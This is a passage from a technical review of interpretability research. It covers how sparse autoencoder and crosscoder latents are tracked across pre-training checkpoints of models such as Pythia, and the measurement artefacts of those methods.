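Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, try to keep the numbering stable. Their method, SAE-Track, works as follows:

1. Fit an SAE with random starting weights to the first checkpoint.
2. Copy it, and continue training the copy on activations from the next checkpoint.
3. Repeat this up to the last checkpoint, treating latent i as the same latent throughout.

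This also takes far fewer training tokens than training each SAE from scratch. For Pythia-410M, the first SAE was trained on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each, and the rest on 15 million each. The total for the 57 checkpoints in that schedule is about 1.1 billion tokens, compared with 17 billion if every SAE had needed 300 million.

The method relies on activations changing gradually. If η is the learning rate, G is an upper limit on the size of the gradient and L limits how fast activations change as the weights change, then one training step changes an activation x by at most about

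‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖ ≤ ηLG.

The proof assumes plain gradient descent and covers a single step. Most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which makes the limit 1,000 times as loose. Continuity is therefore a reason to try the method, but it doesn't guarantee that a latent keeps its identity.

Latents sometimes change their meaning during training. One latent in Pythia-410M was initially active on "firm" in both "hold firm" and "law firm", but by the end of training it responded only to the company sense. It seems reasonable to call this the same latent, which became more specific. Other latents moved to a different token or concept, and it is much less clear what stayed the same apart from the latent's index. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot consistently follow latents from the start of training. Early in the training of one GPT-2 model, the activations for nearly all tokens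 briefly pointed in almost the same direction, which disrupted the tracking.

They also ran the procedure backwards, from the last checkpoint to the first, in case early latents had used up capacity that later ones needed. The overall trends were similar, which supports their conclusions about latents in general, but the two directions could still give different histories for an individual latent.

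SAE-Track gives every decoder vector a length of 1, so the length can't be used to measure how strong a latent is. Instead, Xu and colleagues take the tokens that activate a latent most in the finished model, typically 25 of them, and look up their activations at each earlier checkpoint. They define progress as

M(t) = average cosine between those activations − average cosine between activations of random tokens.

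If M rises, the network is representing those tokens more similarly. This version of the measure needs only the last SAE, so it would still work if the latent could not be traced through the chain of earlier SAEs.

### One dictionary for all checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids matching by fitting one set of latents to all the checkpoints together. Researchers at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024 to compare layers and models, and Ge and colleagues adapted them to pre-training. Let xₜ be the activation that checkpoint t computes for a given token. The crosscoder then works in three steps:

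1. Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix. The crosscoder adds up the encoders' results and applies a sparse activation function S, which gives one set of latent strengths for the token: f = S(Σₜ W_enc,t xₜ + b_enc).
2. Each checkpoint also has its own decoder, which rebuilds that checkpoint's activation from the shared strengths: x̂ₜ = W_dec,t f + b_dec,t.
3. Training adjusts all the encoders and decoders to minimise

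Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(fᵢ · ‖dᵢ,ₜ‖),

where dᵢ,ₜ is the vector that latent i adds at checkpoint t, and ‖dᵢ,ₜ‖ is its length, the decoder norm. The function Ω determines the form of the sparsity penalty. With an L1 penalty, Ω(u) = u.

A latent can keep the same index even if its direction changes at every checkpoint, because it is identified by the set of tokens on which it is active.

If the feature is missing at some checkpoint, the decoder norm there should be small. Suppose the latent has strength 1 on some token, and the activation at checkpoint t contains an amount s of the matching direction. As in the earlier example with French text, an L1 penalty reduces the latent's best contribution from s to s − λ/2, or to zero if s is below λ/2. If the feature is absent, s = 0 and any contribution increases both the reconstruction error and the penalty. The latent has the same strength at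 every checkpoint, so to remove the contribution at just one checkpoint, the crosscoder has to shrink the decoder vector there.

A large norm is weaker evidence that the concept is present. The encoder computes each latent from activations at every checkpoint, including the last. If the finished model recognises plural subjects, a latent for them will mostly be active on words ending in "s". An early checkpoint's decoder can then use this latent to reconstruct whatever those words have in common at that stage, which may only be their spelling.

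The absolute size of the norm is also partly arbitrary. He and colleagues, who use a crosscoder to study how Pythia's readout develops, point out that multiplying a latent's norms at all checkpoints by the same factor doesn't change the fit if its strengths are divided by that factor. We can therefore interpret the shape of the norm's curve over training, but not its height. Ge and colleagues count a latent as present at any checkpoint where its norm is above 0.3. Their loss allows the same rescaling, so these counts are less reliable than the shapes of the curves.

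### Strength and causal effect

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compare two ways of measuring a latent's importance at different checkpoints. The relative decoder norm is the latent's norm at one checkpoint divided by the sum of its norms at all the checkpoints:

‖dₜ‖ / Σₛ ‖dₛ‖.

The Relative Indirect Effect instead depends on what happens to the output when the latent is switched off. For a prompt with one correct and one wrong continuation, let

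m = log p(wrong) − log p(correct).

The indirect effect Eₜ is m after the ablation minus m before it, so it is positive if the latent was helping the model. The relative version is

|Eₜ| / Σₛ |Eₛ|.

The numbers below are for an invented latent for plural subjects in a model choosing between "are" and "is". The odds are p(are) / p(is), and the effect of ablating the latent is ln(odds before / odds after).

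| Training tokens | Decoder norm | Relative decoder norm | Odds before ablation | Odds after ablation | Indirect effect | Relative Indirect Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.0 | 0.40 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 4 billion | 2.0 | 0.40 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 286 billion | 1.0 | 0.20 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 1.39 | 0.70 |

This latent's decoder norm suggests that it appears early in training and then fades, but its causal effect is mostly late. Both measurements can be right, because the information may weaken over training while later layers, which make little use of it at first, come to respond to it much more.

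The causal measure applies only to the chosen task and ignores the sign of the effect. A latent with an effect of −0.5 at one checkpoint and +0.5 at another scores 0.5 at both, so it looks stable even though it went from hurting the model's performance on the task to improving it.

Ablating thousands of latents one by one would be slow, so Bayazit and colleagues estimate the effects from gradients. They measure the slope of m at ten points between zero and the latent's full strength, average the slopes and multiply by the change in strength. Using several points helps when an effect levels off. Suppose a latent has strength 2, and m falls at a rate of 1 as the strength rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The slope at full strength is zero, so using it alone would give an estimate of zero. With ten points at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.8, the slope is −1 at the first five and 0 at the rest,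 for an average of −0.5. Ablating the latent changes its strength by −2, so the estimated effect is 1, which is correct.

The estimate can still be wrong when latents interact, for example if one can take over from another. The calculation shrinks all the latents together, so the slope for one may depend on how far the others have shrunk. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that gradients do not strictly guarantee a causal relationship.

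To test both measures, they ablated the ten latents with the largest estimated effects on each of four agreement tasks, one at a time, and checked how well each measure predicted which of two checkpoints an ablation would affect more. The average rank correlation for the Relative Indirect Effect was 0.945 in Pythia-1B and 0.952 in OLMo-1B. For the relative decoder norm, it was 0.787 and 0.843. The Relative Indirect Effect is itself an estimate of what ablation does, so its high correlation mainly shows that the gradient approximation works for these latents. The decoder norm did quite well for a measure that uses no information about the task, though its correlation was only 0.316 in one comparison.

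### Checks on the crosscoder

Ge and colleagues tested whether forcing one dictionary to fit many checkpoints makes it describe each one poorly. They fitted a crosscoder to 32 Pythia checkpoints, including all 20 saved before step 10,000, and a separate SAE to each checkpoint with the same settings. The crosscoder explained about as much variance at each checkpoint as that checkpoint's SAE, with a similar number of active latents. At the last checkpoint, its trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity was slightly better than the SAE's.

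The comparison somewhat favours the crosscoder, because it can use later checkpoints' activations for the same token when it reconstructs an early activation, while a separate SAE receives only the early activation. The result is good evidence that sharing latents makes reconstruction only slightly worse, but not that each latent matches the right features across checkpoints.

In a second check, Ge and colleagues used a crosscoder with 6,144 latents for Pythia-160M. For each latent at each checkpoint, they trained a linear probe to predict whether the latent was active from that checkpoint's activations alone. If decoder norm measures how strongly the network represents something, the probe should make smaller errors where the norm is larger. The mean correlation between norm and probe error was −0.867, with a standard deviation of 0.153 across latents.

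This supports using the curves to judge when a property becomes readable from the activations. It also partly addresses the concern about information from later checkpoints, because the probe can't use any. But the probe's labels come from the crosscoder, so the probe can't be used to test whether the latent is a sensible unit.

Reconstruction quality can also vary a lot between checkpoints. In Bayazit and colleagues' three-checkpoint crosscoder for Pythia-1B, replacing activations with their reconstructions raised the loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The crosscoder therefore misses more of the information that affects predictions at the last checkpoint than at the earlier two.

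### Shared latents that look new

Crosscoders can also make an old feature look new. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found two ways this happens when crosscoders are trained with an L1 penalty. They compared models before and after fine-tuning, but the same problems can arise when comparing pre-training checkpoints.

Complete Shrinkage occurs when a feature is present in both models but weak in one, and the penalty reduces its norm in that model to zero. With λ = 0.4, a feature that grows from s = 0.15 to 0.3 to 1 over three checkpoints gets contributions of 0, 0.1 and 0.8. The feature then seems to appear one checkpoint late, and its final increase looks eightfold when it was a little over threefold. This bias is a particular problem for research on when features emerge and how suddenly.

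Latent Decoupling occurs when the crosscoder uses two latents for one shared feature. Suppose a latent has strength 2 and a decoder norm of 1 at two checkpoints, so that its L1 penalty is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. The crosscoder could replace it with one latent that exists only at the first checkpoint and another that exists only at the second. The reconstructions would be identical, and the penalty would still be 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4. The loss does not favour the single latent, but anyone reading the decoder norms would conclude that one feature had disappeared and another had emerged.

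Minder and colleagues detect both problems with a method called Latent Scaling. For a latent that seems to exist only in the fine-tuned model, they find the multiple of its contribution that best fits the original model's activations, and divide this by the best multiple for the fine-tuned model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is new, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. The method reveals shrinkage when applied to the reconstruction error and decoupling when applied to the reconstruction.

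To fix this, they use BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents and doesn't penalize the norms. A pair of duplicate latents then uses two of the available places, where a shared latent would use one. The table gives the number of latents that seemed new based on their norms, and the share of these that Latent Scaling identified as false (a ratio above 0.6).

| Models compared | New latents, L1 | False | New latents, BatchTopK | False |
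|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat and medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after further reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

A causal test on Gemma gave similar results. Minder and colleagues added the most chat-specific latents to the base model's activations and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. With BatchTopK, the half of these latents ranked most specific by decoder norm closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions near the start of a response, while the other half closed 6%. With the L1 penalty, ranking latents by norm did not identify the important ones.

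Bayazit and colleagues used an L1 penalty, so some of the latents they describe as specific to one checkpoint may appear so only because of the penalty. Measuring causal effects does not solve this problem, because ablating a latent subtracts its decoder vector from the activation. If the penalty has reduced that vector to zero at one checkpoint, the ablation has no effect there even though the feature is present.

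BatchTopK has its own bias, which favours shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, it selects a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each of two models over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. The bias should grow with the number of checkpoints. With 32, BatchTopK would select a latent that reduces the error by 0.05 at every checkpoint over one that reduces it by 1.0 at a single checkpoint, so the crosscoder could miss features that exist only briefly.

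*ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study language change, adds a check that can relabel an apparently specific latent as shared. It also compares the number of specific latents and their norm ratios with those in null crosscoders. A simple null for pre-training research would be a crosscoder fitted to two copies of the same checkpoint, because any latent that seemed to exist in only one copy would have to be an artefact.

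### Split latents and missing checkpoints

Ge and colleagues argue that their crosscoder should not merge unrelated features. If a latent stood for chess at one checkpoint and French at another, its shared activation would add the French direction to the reconstruction of texts about chess, making it less accurate. They also argue that splitting a shared feature into separate latents would waste space in the dictionary.

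The largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M, which has 98,304 latents, did show some splitting, though. Three of its latents were active on long passages of repeated text, each during a different period of training. Someone who saw only one latent's curve might conclude that the model had learned this feature and then lost it. Larger dictionaries had more such latents, although after step 2,000 almost exactly one was present at a time.

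Ge and colleagues suggest that the latents split because the feature's activity changed slightly during training. That is plausible, because a crosscoder gives a token the same latent strengths at every checkpoint, so it needs more than one latent to represent a feature that first responds to "woman" and later to all words for people. In their version, a latent can drop out on weakly activating tokens at checkpoints where its norm is small, but it can't switch to different tokens. Their sparsity penalty could also explain the split. It isn't L1, but like L1 it adds up a separate term for each checkpoint, so two latents that take turns can incur the same penalty as one that persists, and a large dictionary has room for both.

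No method can recover what happened between checkpoints. The last eight checkpoints that Ge and colleagues used are on average about 14,000 steps, or 29 billion tokens, apart, so a latent could appear and vanish between two of them undetected. When they refitted a crosscoder with every other checkpoint removed, the overall trends were nearly the same. The published Pythia checkpoints also leave a gap between steps 512 and 1,000, just before the large change in direction. Gaps affect SAE-Track more than crosscoders, because SAE-Track needs neighbouring checkpoints to be similar, while a crosscoder can align them by their activity on the same tokens.

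### Cost

Inaba and colleagues trained each SAE in about an hour on two A100 GPUs. Bayazit and colleagues estimate that training a crosscoder with 16,384 latents for a one-billion-parameter model takes about 6 hours on one A100 for two checkpoints, and about 12 hours for three. At the latter rate of 4 hours per checkpoint, a crosscoder covering all 154 Pythia checkpoints would take more than 600 hours for a single layer, even if it fitted in memory.

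Memory is a serious constraint for crosscoders because every checkpoint adds another encoder and decoder. Pythia-160M has activations with 768 entries, so the crosscoder with 98,304 latents and 32 checkpoints has about 4.8 billion weights, roughly 30 times as many as the model itself. SAE-Track can process new checkpoints as training produces them, while adding one to a standard crosscoder requires refitting the shared dictionary.

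## What tracking latents through training has found

At least six studies have followed latents through pre-training. Five decompose activations, and the sixth, by He and colleagues, decomposes the readout. The newest of the five, *Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026), fitted a separate SAE to each checkpoint and matched latents between neighbouring checkpoints if their strengths on the same tokens correlated at 0.5 or above.

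| Study | Models | Where in the network | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Pythia-160M and 6.9B | mainly layers 6 and 16 | 32 |
| Bayazit and colleagues | Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B, BLOOM-1B | middle layer | 4 per model, compared 2 or 3 at a time |
| Inaba and colleagues | a Japanese-English model with 1.8 billion parameters | layer 12 of 24 | 6 |
| Xu and colleagues | mainly Pythia-410M | mainly layer 4 | a series from the first to the last |
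| Stecher and colleagues | Pythia-160M and 410M | four layers in each | 7 |
| He and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, OLMo 2 7B | readout | 32 |

### Latents that exist before training

Most of the latents that Ge and colleagues sampled at random from their crosscoders belonged to one of two groups. Initialisation latents have a substantial decoder norm at step 0, when the weights are random. Their norms drop suddenly around step 128, recover, and then decline slowly. Emergent latents have norms near zero until about step 1,000 and peak at various times after that.

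The latents present at initialisation mostly seem to track individual tokens. Xu and colleagues likewise found latents for single tokens, such as "century", at the first checkpoint of Pythia-410M. In the two lowest layers of Pythia-160M, most of the latents in Ge and colleagues' crosscoders date from initialisation.

Heap and colleagues' results from random networks suggest a mundane explanation for readable latents at step 0, since an SAE can find readable latents for single words in a network that has learned nothing. Such a latent is evidence that the network can tell tokens apart before any training. The order these studies report, with tokens first and concepts later, is therefore partly a consequence of the starting conditions.

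The finished model may still use these latents. In a crosscoder, a latent for "century" can exist at both step 0 and step 143,000 even though its direction and what later layers do with it have changed. The model may therefore have learned to use a latent that was present before training. Ablating it at several checkpoints would show when it began to affect the model's predictions.

Inaba and colleagues describe a different starting point. At steps 10 and 100 of their model's training, most of the latents they examined by hand were uninterpretable and responded to seemingly random fragments of text. Latents for single tokens became common only later. Inaba and colleagues studied layer 12, while Xu and colleagues mainly studied layer 4, which may partly explain the difference. But Ge and colleagues found initialisation latents in the middle of Pythia-160M too, so differences between the SAEs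 or between the models' starting weights may also matter.

The choice of checkpoints can also change the pattern. When He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to the readout of Pythia-1B, 24.1% of its latents were strong early in training and then decayed. They fitted another crosscoder to 32 checkpoints of the same model, starting at step 256, and the share was 0.02%.

The shorter period does not explain this by itself. In the original crosscoder, 25.4% of the latents still qualify as early-decaying when only the parts of their curves from step 256 onwards are counted. Presumably a crosscoder that has to reconstruct nearly random matrices uses some of its latents for them, and one trained without those matrices uses its latents differently.

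OLMo 2 7B seemed to have almost no early-decaying latents in its readout, but its first public checkpoint is at step 150, and He and colleagues conclude that the missing checkpoints could explain the difference from other models. Missing early checkpoints may also hide the initialisation latents in activations. Ge and colleagues' crosscoder with half the checkpoints does not rule this out, because it still covered the earliest steps.

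### The turn around step 1,000

Most latents in Ge and colleagues' crosscoders turn by about 90 degrees around step 1,000. They then rotate more slowly, and their final directions still clearly resemble their directions just after the turn.

The readout changes at about the same time. He and colleagues combined six measures of change, including how much decoder norms change and how far directions rotate, into a score that is high only when several of these changes coincide. In all three Pythia models, the score peaked between steps 512 and 1,621. They fitted 21 crosscoders to these models with various settings and seeds, and 20 gave the same window.

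As a null baseline, they shifted each of the six curves in time independently and recalculated the score. The real peak was higher than expected under this baseline, with p = 0.005 for the two smaller models and p = 0.04 for Pythia-6.9B. In OLMo 2 7B, the score peaked between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but with p = 0.12 this could easily be chance.

The exact timing of the turn is uncertain because Pythia's checkpoints have a gap just before step 1,000. The turn also comes close to the end of Pythia's warm-up, when the learning rate reaches its maximum at step 1,430, so it might be a by-product of the training schedule.

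He and colleagues tested this for the readout by training small models, with 31 million parameters, from the same starting weights. Halving the warm-up did not change when the typical readout latent peaked, at least among the checkpoints they saved. Changing the readout's own learning rate moved the typical peak from step 64 at the normal rate to step 128 at a quarter of that rate and step 32 at four times that rate. They trained only one model per setting, and the result may not apply to the middle layers, where Ge and colleagues measured the turn.

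Xu and colleagues found that latents' directions kept changing even after the texts that activated them most had stopped changing in meaning. They compared each latent's direction at every checkpoint with its final direction. The similarity was usually low at first, rose quickly in the middle of training and levelled off only late. Some of this change may come from the SAE, which SAE-Track continues to train at every checkpoint.

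Stecher and colleagues found the same contrast with separately fitted SAEs. At step 1,000, the activity patterns of the latents they studied already correlated highly with their final patterns, but the latents' directions were almost unrelated to their final directions. The high correlation is partly a result of selection, because they chose latents with stable activity. Still, the set of tokens a latent activates on can clearly settle much earlier in training than its direction does.

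### Word statistics and the two proposed phases

The loss falls steeply in the first thousand steps, even though few of the emergent latents exist yet. Ge and colleagues suggest that the model is mostly learning the frequencies of words and word pairs. They found that early in training, the predictions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B closely matched the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs in a sample of 10 million tokens.

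The training loss also gives a clue to what a model has learned. Suppose a language has four equally common words. A model that knows only these frequencies cannot get its average loss below ln 4, or about 1.39. If each word can be followed by only two others, with equal probability, a model that has learned the pairs can reach ln 2, or about 0.69. Ge and colleagues calculated the corresponding limits for real text and found that the training loss was close to them when the models matched the frequencies.

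They therefore propose that training has a statistical learning phase, in which the model fits these simple counts, and then a feature learning phase, in which it forms sparse features in superposition. This agrees well with the n-gram stages other researchers have found in models' predictions.

Their other evidence for the two phases is a measure of how much of the activation space each latent has to itself:

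Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ · dⱼ)²,

where dᵢ is the latent's decoder vector at a given checkpoint and d̂ᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1. The sum includes the latent itself. Two perpendicular latents of equal length each score 1, for a total of 2. If they point in the same direction, each scores ½, for a total of 1.

The total over all latents fell around the turn and then rose. Ge and colleagues interpret the fall as the initialisation latents being squeezed together to make room for new ones. In the largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M, the total eventually reached about 70% of the number of dimensions. This figure is less informative than the fall, because the total depends on the size of the dictionary and on the somewhat arbitrary scale of the decoder norms.

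The boundary between the phases seems less sharp than their names suggest. He and colleagues trained linear probes on the final activation of Pythia-6.9B to predict whether the subject of a prompt such as "The keys to the cabinet" was singular or plural. By step 512 of pre-training, the probes were almost perfectly accurate on nouns they had not been trained on. Word-pair counts cannot provide this information, because the last word is "cabinet" and the network has to carry the number over from "keys".

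The readout also acquires some structure before step 1,000. He et al. tested whether a probe could recognise 35 broad categories of word, such as nouns for animals, from the rows of Pythia-160M's readout. All 35 were recognisable by step 1,000, and for 33 of them recognition improved most between steps 128 and 1,000. This is easier to reconcile with a statistical phase than the result for subject number is, because words of the same category often follow the same words.

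Other researchers divide training differently. Xu and colleagues describe three phases, in which latents for concepts are mostly noise at first, then form and finally stabilise. Stecher and colleagues also use three phases, but theirs end at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 143,000, which are three of the checkpoints they used. They report that the number of new latents per step fell about fortyfold early in training. Part of this fall comes from the difference in phase length. The second phase is nine times as long as the first, so the rate would fall ninefold even if the same number of latents appeared in each.

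### From single tokens to grammar and concepts

More complex latents tend to appear later, but the link is weak. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 emergent latents from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that unites varied contexts). The correlation between a latent's rating and the time when its norm peaked was 0.309, so timing and complexity share about 10% of their variation. The model based its ratings on the ten texts that activated each latent most, which may make some latents look simpler or more coherent than they are.

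Clearer differences appeared when Ge and colleagues used fixed rules to pick out particular kinds of latent in Pythia-6.9B:

- Previous-token latents respond to whatever follows a particular token, and they emerged mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000.
- Induction latents are active on the second A in a sequence like A B … A and help predict B. They emerged mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.
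- Context-sensitive latents are active on many tokens within a few specific texts, and they emerged over roughly the same period as the induction latents.

The latents' dates are surprisingly late. Induction heads rely on heads that copy information about the previous token, so previous-token latents might be expected to come first. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which would be roughly steps 1,200 to 2,400 on Pythia's schedule, whereas step 10,000 comes after 21 billion tokens. The models are different, and a latent may keep strengthening long after the first induction heads have formed. Either way, a latent's date is a poor guide to when the mechanism behind it formed.

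Latents also differ in how suddenly they emerge. Ge and colleagues found that some emerge abruptly and others gradually. Xu and colleagues measured how similar the network's activations are during training for the tokens that activate a latent in the finished model, and found that this similarity mostly grew gradually. It was usually high from the start for token latents, while for concept latents it started lower and rose over much of training. Latents for related word forms, such as "arrive" and "arrives", were often in between.

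Bayazit and colleagues studied a single skill, subject-verb agreement, and measured which latents affected it at different points in training. In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then levelled off. Each row of the table shows how one latent's causal effect on agreement was divided among three checkpoints.

| What the latent responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
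|---|---|---|---|
| "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| the noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The early latents mostly respond to particular words or parts of words, while many of the later ones respond to grammatical categories. Some of the extreme values may be artefacts of the crosscoder's L1 penalty. People also described the latents after looking at the texts that activated them most. The general trend is still plausible, and Bayazit and colleagues found a similar but slower one in OLMo-1B.

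More surprisingly, the latents keep changing after accuracy levels off. Many of the important latents in Pythia-1B mattered at both 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but others mattered almost entirely at one or the other. Accuracy measures only whether the model prefers the right verb, so the model may have become more confident or begun computing the same answers differently. Ge and colleagues saw something similar in Pythia-160M, where three latents involved in agreement each had the largest effect at different points in training.

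Inaba and colleagues found that token latents became common before concept latents did in the Japanese-English model. At step 10,000, for example, one latent responded to "known" in phrases like "also known as". In the finished model, one latent responded to definitions of terms in either language, and another to descriptions of the smell, colour or state of a substance.

These examples reflect the text that Inaba and colleagues used. They fitted and examined their SAEs on the first 64 tokens of Wikipedia articles, where definitions and alternative names are especially common. Concepts that depend on longer passages would not show up. They also labelled only a small sample by hand, and what counts as a concept is partly a matter of judgement.

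### How languages come to share latents

Inaba and colleagues classified a latent as English or Japanese if at least 90% of the texts that activated it most were in that language, and as mixed otherwise. Most latents were mixed at first. English and Japanese latents became more common by the middle of training, and then the share of mixed latents rose again.

The early mixed latents respond to random fragments that happen to be in both languages, while the late ones often respond to the same meaning in both. The claim that the model learns languages separately and then connects them therefore also depends on reading the texts, because judging by the percentages alone, the model would seem to have returned to where it started.

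Bayazit and colleagues found a similar development in BLOOM-1B, which was trained on many languages. After 6 billion tokens, a latent for main verbs responded only to English text, and the latents that several languages shared were mainly for punctuation. Later, latents for meaning and grammar were shared too, including one for words like "chief", "jefe" and "chefe". There were exceptions, such as a latent for relative pronouns in five languages, which had about the same effect on agreement at 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens.

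To measure sharing more systematically, they found the ten latents that mattered most for agreement in each language and counted how many were the same. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens and was much higher by 341 billion. Accuracy hardly changed between 55 and 341 billion tokens.

Arabic and Hindi shared fewer latents with the other languages, and most of those Hindi did share were for punctuation and brackets. Bayazit and colleagues point out that agreement is more complicated in Arabic and Hindi. A Hindi verb can agree with its object, and the important Hindi latents carried more information about objects. But Arabic and Hindi also use different scripts from the other languages and may have been less well represented in the training data. Results from one layer of one model are not enough to separate these explanations.

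### Whether the model uses the latents

To test whether latents contribute to a task, Ge and colleagues used 1,000 examples per task to estimate the effect of every latent in their largest Pythia-160M crosscoder. They then removed either the most important latents or all the others.

For sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", removing a few dozen latents destroyed the model's preference for the right verb, and keeping only a few dozen restored it. Random latents had much less effect. The important latents included some for plural nouns, which appeared first, and some for the end of a phrase like "near the desk", which appeared later. That order makes sense, because a model can handle "The teachers are" without recognising where such a phrase ends.

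The results were less complete for sentences in which the model has to choose between two names, such as Mary and John. Removing the top latents badly hurt the model's performance, but keeping only those latents did not restore it. The top latents are therefore necessary for the task but not sufficient. Ge and colleagues suggest that the task relies on interactions among many latents.

Stecher and colleagues tested the effect of latents on ordinary text. They found 51 latents in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M that remained stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They call these latents a "carrier scaffold" because they believe the rest of the model's representations develop around them. They removed all of these latents at once, across four layers, and compared the damage with that from removing similar numbers of other latents.

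| Latents removed | Rise in loss, Pythia-160M | Rise in loss, Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Shorter-lived, similar in layer and range of contexts | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Narrow, matched for layer and how often they are active | −0.01 | 0.24 |

In Pythia-410M, the long-lived latents clearly matter more than the others. In Pythia-160M, the uncertainty ranges for the first two groups overlap considerably (0.51 to 1.26 and 0.27 to 0.90). Stecher and colleagues report a gap of about 91-fold between the long-lived and narrow latents in that model, but this ratio means little because one of the two effects is indistinguishable from zero.

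An appendix to the study makes the result much less impressive. Stecher and colleagues divided the 51 latents in Pythia-160M by how confidently a language model could describe them. Removing the 32 that were easier to describe raised the loss by only 0.001. Removing the other 19 raised it by 0.91, which accounts for the whole effect. Many of these 19 respond to encoding errors, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, and HTML separators.

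Stecher and colleagues argue that their scaffold is more than a product of how text is split into tokens, because the readable latents also meet the criteria for inclusion. But those latents did not contribute measurably to the model's predictions. The ablation is therefore evidence that the model depends on some low-level latents, but not that it is built around a readable core.

They also replaced the long-lived latents' final decoder directions with those from step 1,000. This raised the loss by 0.96 in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than removing the latents did. They take this as evidence that most of training adjusts the directions of latents whose function is already fixed.

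A simpler explanation may be that the directions at step 1,000 are almost unrelated to the final ones, so using them adds a misleading signal, which can easily be worse than adding none. A comparison with random directions would show whether the early directions contain anything useful to the finished model. The test also changes only the SAE's decoder, whereas Dahiya and Blondin changed the model's own weights by transplanting attention heads.

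### When a latent's history is partly the method's

Stecher and colleagues report that 73% of the long-lived latents in Pythia-160M, and 59% in Pythia-410M, were already present at step 1,000. But they count a latent as long-lived only if it is stable in four of the six later checkpoints, which excludes any latent that appeared after step 40,000. They also cite as support that every latent stable in all six checkpoints was present at step 1,000, though this follows from requiring stability in all six.

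Their attempt to predict which latents would last is more informative. Using only activity at step 1,000, a simple classifier scored a future long-lived latent above another latent about 80% of the time. Long-lived latents are rare, so most of its predictions were still wrong. In Pythia-160M, 4 of its top 37 choices (11%) were correct, compared with the 1.2% expected from random guessing.

The most useful clue to whether a latent would survive was how broadly it was active. Stecher and colleagues suggest that broad latents survive because they receive a training signal from more contexts. Broad latents may also be easier for the next SAE to find again. Stecher and colleagues trained each SAE on a few hundred thousand tokens at most, compared with 800 million for the crosscoders of Ge and colleagues. Stecher and colleagues also ignored latents that were active on less than 0.5% of tokens,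 which would exclude most specific concepts. Repeating the analysis with other seeds and a longer-trained SAE gave similar numbers of long-lived latents, so the broad ones at least seem fairly stable.

The last layer of Pythia-160M shows how a dictionary can mislead. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active latents there fell from 612 to 39, while the model's loss continued to improve. By the end of training, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions did more damage than replacing them with their average. Training the SAE on ten times as many tokens did not bring the latents back.

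The activations had come to vary mostly along about 13 directions, and the SAE could no longer break them down usefully. Someone who counted only the latents that disappeared could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the network had forgotten hundreds of features.

### Information that the outputs do not yet show

A model's outputs can also be a misleading guide to when it learned something. At step 512, probes could already read subject number from Pythia-6.9B's activations almost perfectly, but the model's choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance. He and colleagues also tried readouts from other checkpoints on the same activations, and even the best intermediate one did no better.

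The probe is stronger evidence than the experiment that applied the finished model's readout to activations from step 1,000 of Pythia-1B. Using the finished model's readout raised accuracy on agreement from 80% to 92.5%, but first rotating it to match the one from step 1,000 as closely as possible lowered accuracy to 56.6%. The improvement therefore depended on the exact orientation of the finished model's readout, so it is hard to say how much it reveals about what the activations contained.

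To test whether a slow readout causes such delays, He and colleagues used the small models in which they had varied the readout's learning rate. They compared how well a probe and the model could predict which of four frequency classes, from common to rare, the next token would belong to. The early gap between the two was larger when the readout learned more slowly. It closed by step 2,048 in the model with the slowest readout and by step 1,024 in the others.

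The faster readout also lowered the loss early in training, but this advantage mostly disappeared. After 270 million tokens, the model with four times the normal rate had a loss 1.20 lower than the model with the normal rate. By the end of these runs, at 10 billion tokens, all the losses were within 0.06 of one another.

This is good evidence that the readout's learning rate affects when information reaches the output. The effect may be smaller in larger models, because the readout makes up about 42% of the parameters in these small models but only about 10% in Pythia-1B. The task was also much simpler than grammar.

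### How general the order is

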